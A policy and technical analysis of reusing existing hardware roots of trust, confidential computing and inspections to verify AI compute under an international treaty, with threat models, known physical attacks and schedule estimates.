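Baker and colleagues argue that mutual suspicion is easier to manage if both sides use the same simple design for separate monitoring equipment, such as sensors and network taps. All parties would agree on an open-source design, keep it as simple as possible and perhaps develop it together. They would observe the devices being manufactured, scan the finished ones and take apart a random sample. The prover could also limit what each device transmits or disconnect it from the internet.

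A shared design would discourage sabotage, because a state that planted a weakness in it would have to install the same weakness in its own data centres, where the rival might find and use it. A saboteur could avoid that risk by secretly altering one batch, but if each side picked its devices at random from a common stock, the saboteur could not be sure which side would get the altered ones. Buying from several suppliers would also help. Baker and colleagues suggest running the same calculation on devices from different makers, so that a backdoor in one would make the results differ unless the others had it too.

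The imaging results support this case for devices that do not need an advanced manufacturing process. A signing chip or the controller for a power sensor could use 40-nanometre or older technology, where the Bochum team found every planted change. Its designers could also leave out the lookalike cells. A network tap that must keep up with an AI cluster would probably need a faster chip, which would be harder to inspect. Baker and colleagues themselves call the security measures challenging.

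The argument fits AI accelerators badly because they are among the most complex chips in production, their makers keep most of the design secret, and each side would prefer its own supplier. Caliptra is small enough for joint review, but inside an accelerator it depends on circuits that the other side may never see. The two governments could more plausibly agree on a stand-alone security chip whose keys and firmware they controlled together. The chip could use Caliptra's published design or provide the functions of a discrete TPM. Both governments could then accept its signature, but the chip would still need trustworthy measurements from the accelerator to sign.

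## How far the protection holds when a state owns the hardware

Even if two governments shared the signing keys, agreed on the firmware and watched the factory, the finished chips would still spend years in buildings that one of them controls. That government, the prover, could open a server, attach equipment to it, or send a few chips to a laboratory. If it learned to forge reports this way, they would look genuine despite the earlier precautions.

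### Which attacks vendors promise to stop

A vendor's threat model lists the attacks that a product should withstand. If an attack is out of scope, the vendor has not promised to stop it and may not fix the product if someone succeeds. The table includes SGX, Intel's older confidential computing technology, and SEV-SNP, AMD's current one.

| Product | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPU confidential computing | Software attacks, replayed messages, attacks on the encryption, and "basic physical attacks" | "Sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service |
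| Intel SGX and TDX | Attacks by the host's software | Attacks with a device connected to the memory |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Attacks by the host's software | What AMD calls "physical vector attacks" |
| Caliptra 2.1 | Software attacks, and physical attacks that leave the chip's package closed | "Depackaging or delayering" |

Nertney and Mandakolathur give one example of what NVIDIA means by a basic attack that its protection should prevent, in which a device on the PCIe or memory connections leaks data or code. The GPU encrypts what it sends and uses a check value and message counter to reject anything that someone has altered or sent twice. Protected mode also closes the debugging port and limits the server-management controller to general information about the card's health. The white paper does not define what makes an attack sophisticated rather than basic.

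NVIDIA cannot achieve the memory part of this goal alone, because the confidential virtual machine's data sits in the CPU's memory and the CPU makers promise less protection. When researchers defeated that memory protection in October 2025, AMD announced no fix because physical attacks "are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP" (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel also left its "previous out of scope statement" unchanged (*TEE.fail*, 2025).

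Caliptra's threat model goes further. CHIPS Alliance assumes that an attacker may measure the chip's radio emissions, heat, sound and electrical signals, and may try to disturb it from outside. For the most valuable secrets, it also assumes that the attacker controls all the replaceable code on the chip, including Caliptra's own. Attacks that involve opening the chip are formally out of scope, although the specification advises chip makers to shield the fuses against an expert who attempts one. A state's laboratory could certainly open a chip, and the tools that let a verifier compare a chip with its design also let a prover study the chip for weaknesses.

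These limits matter more under a treaty, where the prover controls physical access to the chips, than they do for a cloud company's customers. NVIDIA designed the H100's protections for customers sharing a cloud, and Ansari cites RAND's finding that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

### What a security certificate tests

The best-known standard for certifying cryptographic products is FIPS 140-3, which the US and Canadian governments use. A manufacturer defines the boundary of its module, which can be a chip, a circuit board or a program. An accredited laboratory then checks, among other things, that the module uses approved algorithms correctly, tests itself, and restricts who can manage its keys.

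The FIPS 140 standard for cryptographic modules has four security levels. Level 1 requires little physical protection beyond production-grade parts, while Level 2 requires that tampering leave visible evidence, such as a broken seal. At Level 3, opening a cover must trigger a response, such as erasing the keys. Level 4 requires the module to detect intrusion from any direction and to protect itself against abnormal voltage and temperature. A treaty negotiator therefore learns little from the label "FIPS certified" without also knowing the level and which components fall inside the certified boundary.

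Even a Level 4 certificate covers only particular versions of the hardware and firmware, and only what is inside the module's boundary. A certified module could correctly sign a false operation count from an uncertified circuit next to it. The laboratory tests against a list of requirements and does not spend years trying to break the product, as a state might. Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, does include a search for vulnerabilities, but it assumes an attacker with a certain level of skill, time and equipment. A verifier would have to judge whether that attacker is as capable as the prover.

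Certification can miss weaknesses. Baker and colleagues give the example of a graduate student with a laptop who broke Intel's trusted platform module in 2020, despite its high security certification. Certification is still useful because it rules out many basic mistakes, but a treaty would also need its own tests, in which skilled teams had the design documents and many samples they were allowed to destroy.

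### The record so far

Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to confidence in the security features of AI chips and suggest, or at least imply, ways to reduce each one.

| Obstacle | Reason for doubt | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed track record | Individual researchers with small budgets have defeated leading companies' products | Some products have improved |
| Weak security practices | Makers seldom have outside specialists attack their designs, and most fast chips lack a module reserved for security | Independent testing and separate security modules |
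| Performance against security | Makers profit from faster chips and earlier releases | A separate verification device |
| Untrusted suppliers | A designer or factory could insert a flaw | Disclosure and inspection of the hardware |
| Untrusted surroundings | The owner controls the building and the network | Cameras and secure design |
| Difficulty of repair | Nobody can change the circuits of a finished chip | Firmware updates, for some flaws |

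Companies could change their security practices fairly quickly, which might improve their record. Baker and colleagues consider the other four obstacles inherent to high-performance chips.

Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. That is too many for a verifier to assume that any one version will stay secure for the life of a treaty. But the count does not distinguish minor faults from ones that expose a key, and it partly reflects how hard people looked for vulnerabilities. Intel was also comparing itself with a competitor, which may have biased the count.

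Efforts to find hardware vulnerabilities vary a good deal. Intel reported that its own staff found all 21 of the hardware vulnerabilities it discovered in 2024, although it has worked with outside reviewers. According to Baker and colleagues, NVIDIA stated that it had no bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. Other companies seldom offer more than $100,000, even for critical hardware flaws, and an intelligence service could easily offer more. CNAS recommends a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in today's AI chips, which would cost very little compared with the chips.

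Security specialists whom Baker and colleagues interviewed often recommended moving the protective functions into a dedicated module. One of them said that researchers had broken every such module they had obtained. A dedicated module may therefore fail when a state owns it.

Phones provide the main evidence that hardware security can improve. In the early to mid-2010s, owners commonly bypassed the iPhone's secure boot to install unapproved software, which is called jailbreaking. Baker and colleagues quote a 2024 assessment that publicly known methods now work only on phones whose owners haven't updated the operating system for several years. This suggests that a company with a strong commercial reason can make attacks much harder over about a decade. It does not prove that an iPhone would withstand a state, because governments may have methods that they keep secret.

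### Physical-access findings since 2025

Several recent findings affect the evidence that a treaty would reuse.

- In 2025 two groups of researchers defeated Intel's SGX on third-generation Xeon servers with physical access, which Intel considered out of scope.
- In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company extended one of these results to newer servers with Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, and neither vendor changed its position on physical attacks.
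- SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that their October result also breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation, although Intel and AMD still treated physical access as out of scope.
- AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* acknowledges that a privileged attacker with access to the motherboard could compromise protected virtual machines, but AMD plans no repair.
- AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns another physical attack outside the threat model, for which AMD nevertheless released firmware mitigations in December 2025.

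The result for GPUs follows from NVIDIA's design, which relies on the CPU's confidential virtual machine, so a failure in the CPU can undermine the combined evidence even if nobody has touched the GPU. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the October researchers forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements and that Intel's verification accepted it at the highest trust level.

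A forged report is worse for a treaty verifier than a data leak because it could contain whatever reference values the verifier expected, with a valid signature and a fresh nonce. The workload certificates and the checks that tie a virtual machine to a known server would also fail if they relied on the CPU's report alone. University researchers have forged such reports, so it is hard to assume that a government could not. A verifier should treat reports from the affected CPUs as evidence only if it has other reasons to believe that nobody has tampered with the server.

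### Flaws in firmware and flaws in silicon

A flaw does less damage to a treaty if the vendor can repair chips that are already installed. If the fault is in replaceable firmware or in microcode (the CPU's lowest level of updatable code), the vendor can sign a new version. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes a flaw of this kind, in which a malicious hypervisor could interfere with a protected virtual machine through an undocumented setting. AMD released mitigations. The treaty could set a deadline for installing such an update, after which the verifier would reject reports from older versions.

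An update gives an NVIDIA GPU or a Caliptra block a new attestation key, but an attacker who has extracted the secret in the fuses can derive that key too. The verifier would then have to stop trusting that chip's identity, and the vendor could not restore that trust with an update.

Flaws in the boot code or the circuits are permanent. According to the forum post, microcode cannot repair the weakness in Intel's memory encryption, which affects every TDX-capable CPU since the fourth Xeon generation. A treaty could then either require new CPUs or allow the existing ones and guard the servers in some other way.

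Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing flawed GPUs would cost $120 billion, based on 4 million chips at $30,000 each. The chip count comes from an estimate of NVIDIA's data-centre GPU shipments in 2023, and the price is a 2023 figure for the H100. Both are out of date, and not every GPU shipped that year was an H100. NVIDIA's sales have grown rapidly since, so the installed stock is much larger, but a flaw might affect only one generation. At the same price, every million affected GPUs would cost $30 billion to replace.

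Besides the expense, replacing 4 million GPUs would take as many data-centre GPUs as NVIDIA shipped in 2023, and customers would want the same factory output for new systems. The old GPUs could no longer be used to prove what they were doing, but they would still be just as useful for secret training, so inspectors would have to guard them or watch the owner destroy them.

A flaw in the CPUs would be cheaper to deal with. A typical server has two CPUs for eight GPUs, so 4 million GPUs would need about 1 million CPUs. At $10,000 each, replacing them would cost $10 billion, if a sound replacement existed and fitted the same servers.

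### Evidence of tampering and inspections

Ansari argues that the right standard is tamper-evidence, as in nuclear safeguards, so a treaty may not need hardware that a state cannot break. Ansari's goal depends on the adversary. Companies and well-funded private groups should find that cheating costs more than complying, while a state should expect an attack on its own chips to leave traces for inspectors to find.

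The argument depends partly on scale. A national laboratory could cut open and alter a few chips, but Ansari considers it implausible that even a very capable state would do this to thousands. Because each chip has its own key, a stolen key would let the prover impersonate only that chip. This reasoning is sound for attacks that require a microscope and weeks of work on every chip, but it is less reassuring about the October 2025 attack, which did not require opening the processor. A tamper-evident package around the chip would not have revealed that attack, so a treaty would have to require protection for the whole server.

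Seals, cameras and inspections each cover a different part of this task, and each requires the owner to give up some privacy or convenience.

| Measure | What it adds | What it can miss | What the owner must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals on servers or racks | Evidence that someone opened the enclosure | Activity that does not require opening it, or a very good copy of the seal | Repairs under an agreed procedure |
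| Cameras in the data hall | A record of who approached the machines between visits | Events outside the picture, or a falsified recording | A record of staff movements and equipment |
| Random inspections | A check of the seals, the cameras and a sample of machines | Alterations outside the sample | Foreign inspectors in the building |

The prover could replace an ordinary camera's pictures, so Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras. The recordings could stay on site in a sealed device until inspectors arrived, which would protect the owner's secrets better than a live feed. Each seal would need a unique pattern that inspectors could compare with their own record.

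Lasting evidence gives inspectors more than one chance. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers, and the owner has tampered with five servers. Inspectors examine 75 randomly chosen servers every month and recognise a damaged seal whenever they see one. An altered server has a 94 per cent chance of escaping any one month's sample, so the chance of finding at least one of the five is

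1 − 0.94⁵ ≈ 0.27 in one month, and

1 − 0.94⁶⁰ ≈ 0.98 in twelve months.

If the damage left no mark, the owner could remove added equipment before each visit, and the later samples would add much less. The calculation also assumes the owner cannot repair a seal perfectly. An owner who could do so would defeat all twelve inspections in the same way.

A high chance of detection within a year may deter a state that expects serious consequences. It may not stop a forbidden training run that takes 30 days, since the inspectors in this example would probably miss the altered servers during the first month. They could examine more machines, but that would make the inspections more intrusive.

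If each of the 1,250 servers had to be opened for repairs once a year, more than three seals a day would need replacing, or about 34 a day for 100,000 GPUs. Inspectors could live near the site and replace them, or the owner's staff could do it on camera and keep the broken seals for the next inspection. Using the owner's staff would cause less delay but give a dishonest owner more opportunities to cheat.

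The visits themselves could expose secrets, such as the layout of a cluster, the types of chip in it, or how the owner connects and cools them. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear arms control, where representatives of the inspected state have accompanied inspectors continuously for decades. Escorts can keep inspectors away from screens and storage devices, but the treaty has to guarantee that the inspectors choose which servers to examine. A host who could postpone a visit by a week could remove evidence before the inspectors arrived.

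Ansari rates ordinary physical inspections as "currently deployable" but labour-intensive, and notes that they cannot monitor a site continuously. Brundage and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, consider a stricter regime not yet feasible technically or organisationally. It would include short-notice inspections, hardware attestation, destructive testing and continuous monitoring for deception.

The nuclear comparison has limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, can account for nuclear material and test the surroundings for traces of undeclared work, but a GPU leaves no comparable residue after a forbidden calculation. If a seal is intact, the chip is probably as inspectors left it, but they still depend on its records to know what it computed. The owner could also exploit a software flaw over the network without breaking the seal, so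 the verifier would need prompt firmware updates as well as inspections.

Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that someone still has to design and manufacture. Seals are simpler, but manufacturers designed existing servers for easy access. A sealed enclosure has to let in power, cooling and network cables without leaving a gap big enough for someone to reach the board.

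## How much time reuse would save

A program that reuses existing roots of trust does not have to design identity keys, measured boot or signed reports, but it still has to add the functions a treaty needs, protect them from the chips' owner, and deploy the result on enough machines. The amount of work left depends on whether engineers update the firmware of installed chips, put an existing root of trust into the next chip generation, or add a separate device built from an open design.

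### What each route saves and leaves to do

A firmware update is the quickest option to start because nobody has to design, fabricate or replace a chip. Petrie and Aarne point out that several companies make the components around an accelerator, so a project could start with one of those components without the accelerator designer's help. The component's maker would still have to sign the new firmware.

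Software inside today's confidential virtual machines needs even less permission, since a third party can write it. Petrie and Aarne recommend developing automated checks there, because most of that work should carry over to dedicated hardware with access to the same information. Building a weak early version would then shorten the work on a stronger one.

On the next-generation route, the chip maker adds an existing block such as Caliptra to its new design. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes adding third-party blocks as standard in modern chip design. The circuits it proposes have fewer than 40,000 transistors each. Caliptra's full subsystem is far larger and also controls how the chip starts, so integrating it would take more work than adding those circuits. The new chips would then have to replace the old ones.

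A separate device doesn't have to wait for a new accelerator. Petrie and Aarne outline a third-party programme, costing $10 million to $100 million, to build a guarantee processor into a network card. They estimate the effort in person-years, where one person-year is the work one person does in a year.

| Task | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Adapt existing tamper-evidence methods to AI servers | 2–10 |
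| Study existing network cards | 2–4 |
| Design an open-source processor block | 10–40 |
| Create a language for recording computations, with tools to translate programs into it | About 24 |
| Write basic compliance checks | 4 |
| Explore more advanced checks | 10 or more |

The low figures add up to 42 person-years without the advanced checks, and the high figures to at least 92 with them. Starting from OpenTitan or Caliptra would mainly shorten the design of the processor block. Even if it removed that task completely, it would save only 10 of the 42 person-years, or 40 of the 92. It could save even less calendar time, because teams can do many of the tasks in parallel.

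Petrie and Aarne also suggest running some of the checks on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. They propose this mainly because outsiders could audit the configuration, but it could also spare the programme from fabricating a custom chip. The device would still need fast encryption, an enclosure, and permission from data centre operators. Large cloud companies have their own network hardware and protocols. Petrie and Aarne think the companies could replace these, but at a cost.

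| | Firmware update | Root of trust in the next chip | Separate device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that reuse removes | Chip design, fabrication and replacement | Design of the identity and measurement block, and part of its review | Design of the block that holds the keys |
| New functions | Timed replies, licences and possibly counts | A usage counter and a trustworthy connection to it | A fast processor, encryption and compliance checks |
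| Integration | With the maker's closed firmware | With the chip's fuses, boot code and other controllers | With servers, networks and cooling |
| Independent testing | Every firmware release | The finished chip as well as the block | The device, its enclosure and its link to the accelerator |
| Key arrangements | Who signs updates and licences | Also who installs and certifies keys at the factory | Who certifies the devices and approves their updates |
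| Installation | Every owner loads the update | New chips displace old ones | Technicians fit a device to every server or rack |

### Published estimates and what they rest on

Nobody has completed a programme of this kind, so most published schedules rest on expert judgement. The main figures come from CNAS and from the two FlexHEG papers, which propose the guarantee processor and its enclosure. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum essay, combines some of these figures into a longer forecast. The think tank IFP proposes a research programme with a budget and an end date.

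| Source | Work covered | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Adequate hardware security, by leading chip firms | 18 months to 4 years | Expert judgement |
| Ansari, citing CNAS | Wide deployment after development | A further 4 years | Taken from CNAS |
| Petrie and colleagues | Very strong physical security and sophisticated verification protocols | "Several years" | Expert judgement |
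| Petrie and Aarne | Adding new hardware to all leading accelerator designs | 1–4 years | Rough expert judgement |
| Petrie and Aarne | New chips displacing old ones in frontier AI development | 2.7–3.9 years | Data on NVIDIA's installed computing power |
| Petrie and Aarne | Deployment by firmware or retrofit, if integration is easy | 2–4 years | Expert judgement |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | Replacing the chips in major data centres | 3–5 years | The essay's own estimate |
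| IFP | A mature prototype | 3 years and about $30 million | Programme proposal |

CNAS's range covers hardening chips against tampering. CNAS expects firms to close the remaining gaps in current chips with moderate effort by extending existing functions, so reuse shortens the work that CNAS already thought fairly easy. O'Gara and colleagues list similar open problems: resistance to tampering, privacy for owners, and designs flexible enough for different chips and networks.

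With the further four years for deployment, Ansari's figures total 5.5 to 8 years. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* takes a different figure from the same CNAS study, 4 to 8 years just to develop fully tamper-proof chips. The essay cites a comparison of threat models, so the two figures may refer to different levels of protection. It subtracts about a year, with little confidence, for progress since 2024, then adds time to replace chips in major data centres, reaching 6 to 12 years. It gives 3 to 8 years for tamper-evident retrofits backed by inspections.

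Petrie and Aarne estimate that integrated hardware would take a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work, which is close to Ansari's estimate. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Onni Aarne co-wrote both the CNAS study and the FlexHEG papers. Petrie and Aarne also acknowledge that NVIDIA does not publish its design timelines. They cite unnamed sources who say a major architecture change takes three years from design to rollout.

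The displacement figure has the best factual basis. It comes from an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, which found that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips was doubling every 10 months. If all the growth comes from chips with the new security hardware and nobody scraps an old chip, the old chips' share of the total after t months is

share = 2^(−t/10).

That gives about 11 per cent after 2.7 years and 4 per cent after 3.9 years. Petrie and Aarne note that slower growth would lengthen the wait. They measure when old chips stop being useful for frontier development. A treaty's measure would be stricter, because a few per cent of a very large stock could still support a secret project.

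IFP's three-year figure covers only the work up to a prototype that functions in a realistic environment. Industry would then have to turn the prototype into a product before deployment. None of these schedules starts until the work is funded. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype that month, but that none was active when the essay appeared. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. By their estimate, a retrofit programme that started in January 2027 would finish between 2029 and 2031.

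### Ansari's feasibility ratings

Ansari rates how mature each mechanism is but does not predict a completion date. For the ratings, Ansari adapts technology readiness levels, a common engineering scale that runs from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (a system proven in use).

| Rating | Readiness level | Examples relevant to reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Physical inspections |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Timed location checks in software; attestation with existing commercial hardware; a chip register |
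| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Operation counters on the chip; workload attestation; guarantee processors; attestation that resists a state |
| Speculative | 1 | Training runs that start only with several governments' signatures |

These ratings come from a review of published work, not from tests, and Ansari chose the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The rating for workload attestation is probably a little too pessimistic for tests on one server because it leaves out NVIDIA's multi-GPU protection, but physical attacks remain a problem.

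Existing roots of trust help most with the near-term group. The functions a treaty would need to limit training, such as trustworthy counts and attestation that resists attack by a state, mostly require research that reuse cannot replace. IFP's prototype would reach level 5 or 6, so even a successful three-year programme would only move the guarantee processor to "near-term".

### A worked schedule

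The following inputs are assumptions, chosen to make the effect of reuse easy to see.

| Step | New root of trust | Reused root of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Design, or adaptation of an existing design | 24 months | 6 months |
| Silicon, from integration to finished chips | 24 months | 24 months |
| Independent evaluation | 12 months | 12 months |
| Total | 60 months | 42 months |

The history of open roots of trust suggests that these inputs are, if anything, optimistic. OpenTitan took about 63 months to get from its launch to the announcement that production chips were being fabricated, and that does not include the year of evaluation assumed here. Caliptra 1.0 came out in February 2024. A chip maker that adapted it in 6 months and spent 24 months on silicon would have had finished chips by August 2026, but by October there was no public confirmation of Caliptra in a leading AI accelerator.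 Makers may have waited for version 2 or used Caliptra without announcing it, so the lack of confirmation is only weak evidence against the six-month assumption.

The 24 months assumed for the silicon step may be too long. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* says that a complex chip typically enters production in 9 to 12 months if the first silicon works. But the 24 months also include fitting the security block into the rest of the chip. A serious mistake requires new masks, which add months to the schedule and tens of millions of dollars to the cost.

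Suppose that a failed evaluation costs one more silicon and evaluation cycle, or 36 months, and that the second attempt always passes. If q is the chance that the new design fails and r the chance that the reused one does, the average times in months are

new design: 60 + 36q

reused design: 42 + 36r.

Reuse is faster on average as long as

r − q < 18 ÷ 36 = 0.5.

The reused design could therefore be up to 50 percentage points more likely to fail and still finish sooner on average. If the new design had a 20 per cent chance of failing, the reused design would be slower on average only if its own chance of failing were above 70 per cent.

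That margin depends heavily on the second attempt passing. If every attempt had the same chance of failure as the first, the average number of failures would be q ÷ (1 − q) for the new design and r ÷ (1 − r) for the reused one. With q still at 20 per cent, the new design would take 69 months on average, and the reused design would take just as long if r were only 43 per cent. A design that reviewers could repair after one failure is therefore a much better candidate for reuse than one with a basic weakness that causes repeated failures.

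The time saved also depends on how long adaptation takes. Six months may be enough to add identity and measured boot, but adding a usage counter, a connection to the arithmetic units and controls on every other firmware path would take longer. The next table varies only the adaptation time, again assuming at most one failure.

| Time to adapt the existing design | Saving if both designs are equally likely to fail | Extra failure risk that cancels the saving |
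|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18 months | 50 percentage points |
| 12 months | 12 months | 33 percentage points |
| 18 months | 6 months | 17 percentage points |
| 24 months | None | None |

So far the example assumes that nothing else holds up the programme. Suppose a second team develops protection against tampering at the same time, and that evaluation cannot begin until both parts are ready. If adapting or designing the root of trust takes a months and the tamper protection takes h months, the total without failures is

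T = max(a + 24, h) + 12.

The first part is ready after 48 months with a new root of trust and after 30 months with a reused one. The time saved by reuse depends on how long the tamper protection takes, and CNAS's estimate of 18 months to 4 years covers almost exactly the range in which the saving changes.

| Time for tamper protection | Total with a new root of trust | Total with a reused one | Saving |
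|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 60 months | 42 months | 18 months |
| 36 months | 60 months | 48 months | 12 months |
| 48 months | 60 months | 60 months | None |

If tamper protection takes as long as CNAS's upper estimate, reuse won't make the finished chip available any sooner. It would still save money and engineers' time, and it could let the parties test attestation while they wait for the tamper protection. To shorten the whole program, they would have to start with the enclosure, or accept tamper-evident servers and inspections instead of tamper-proof chips.

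Product cycles can also increase or eliminate the saving. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* puts the gap between NVIDIA's data-centre architectures at one to two years. Suppose a reused block is ready in month 6 of the programme and a new one in month 24, 18 months apart. If the manufacturer fixes the main parts of its designs in months 12 and 36, the reused block makes the first date and the new one waits for the second, so reuse saves two years. If the dates are months 24 and 48, both blocks go into the same chip and reuse saves nothing.

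Avoiding new silicon saves more time than reusing a design. Under the same assumptions, a firmware update would take 18 months, with 6 for adaptation and 12 for evaluation, and a failure would not require new chips. Owners could install the update without waiting for old hardware to disappear. If new chips displace old ones at Petrie and Aarne's pace, the total for a new chip is 7.7 to 8.9 years with a new root of trust and 6.2 to 7.4 years with a reused one. Reuse therefore saves 18 months, less than a fifth of the longer schedule.

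### Early deployment and the risk of lock-in

Eighteen months can still matter a lot while the stock of chips is growing so fast. If it kept doubling every 10 months, an 18-month delay would leave about three and a half times as much computing power without the new hardware. Petrie and Aarne expect that AI development after 2030 may run on hardware that companies install before then. Ansari adds that governments can require such features only while a few manufacturers dominate advanced chips, and that this period may last no longer than the development programme.

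Petrie and colleagues imagine a first system that combines today's confidential computing with a custom network card, locks, seals and cameras. Running it in ordinary data centres would reveal things that laboratory tests cannot, including design flaws and how often legitimate repairs set off alarms. Governments might then trust it enough to use it as a stopgap in a crisis while they jointly reviewed the design and prepared a better one.

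CNAS similarly proposes a staged rollout. Firmware licences would come first, as an extra precaution for exports to places with a high risk of smuggling. Tamper-evident devices would follow, with progress towards full tamper-proofing in later chip generations. Governments could also require the features in new chips without using them immediately, so that the features would be ready for a later agreement.

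The danger is that the first version stays in use. Ansari warns that a weak mechanism can create a false sense of security and delay better ones. A ministry that already receives thousands of reports a day that appear valid may struggle to justify paying for a replacement, particularly if the reports are forged and nothing seems wrong. A CNAS commentary (2022) on US chip policy described the hardware side of the problem, in which devices "vulnerable by design" are deployed and their owners are helpless once an adversary takes control.

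How serious a flaw is depends on where it lies. The maker can fix a firmware flaw in the next release, and Petrie and Aarne describe a way to make owners install it. Each operating licence would name the oldest firmware version allowed, and the chip would stop if its version were older. With three-month licences, an owner could delay a fix by at most three months. Shorter licences would speed up fixes but give operators more work, so Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering them over one-way data links, which would let licences in without letting the owner's data out.

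Permanent guarantees are harder to correct. An owner may want assurance that no future rule can disable a chip completely, and designers could provide it with a minimal mode that nobody can revoke. Petrie and Aarne caution that if researchers then found a flaw in that mode, nobody could repair it without the owner's cooperation. A fault in a chip's boot code is worse, because the only fix may be to replace the chip.

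This favours deploying some mechanisms sooner than others. Firmware checks can be withdrawn or replaced, so the parties could introduce them early in declared data centres to supplement inspections. A plug-in device is also fairly easy to replace if its connections follow a common standard. A root of trust built into millions of accelerators deserves a full independent evaluation before the design is final, even if that uses up much of the time saved by reuse.

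The parties could also agree to accept reports from the first version for only a limited time. Most estimates of how long a stronger replacement would take are longer than three years, so under a three-year limit the parties would have to start paying for the replacement before they put the first version into use.
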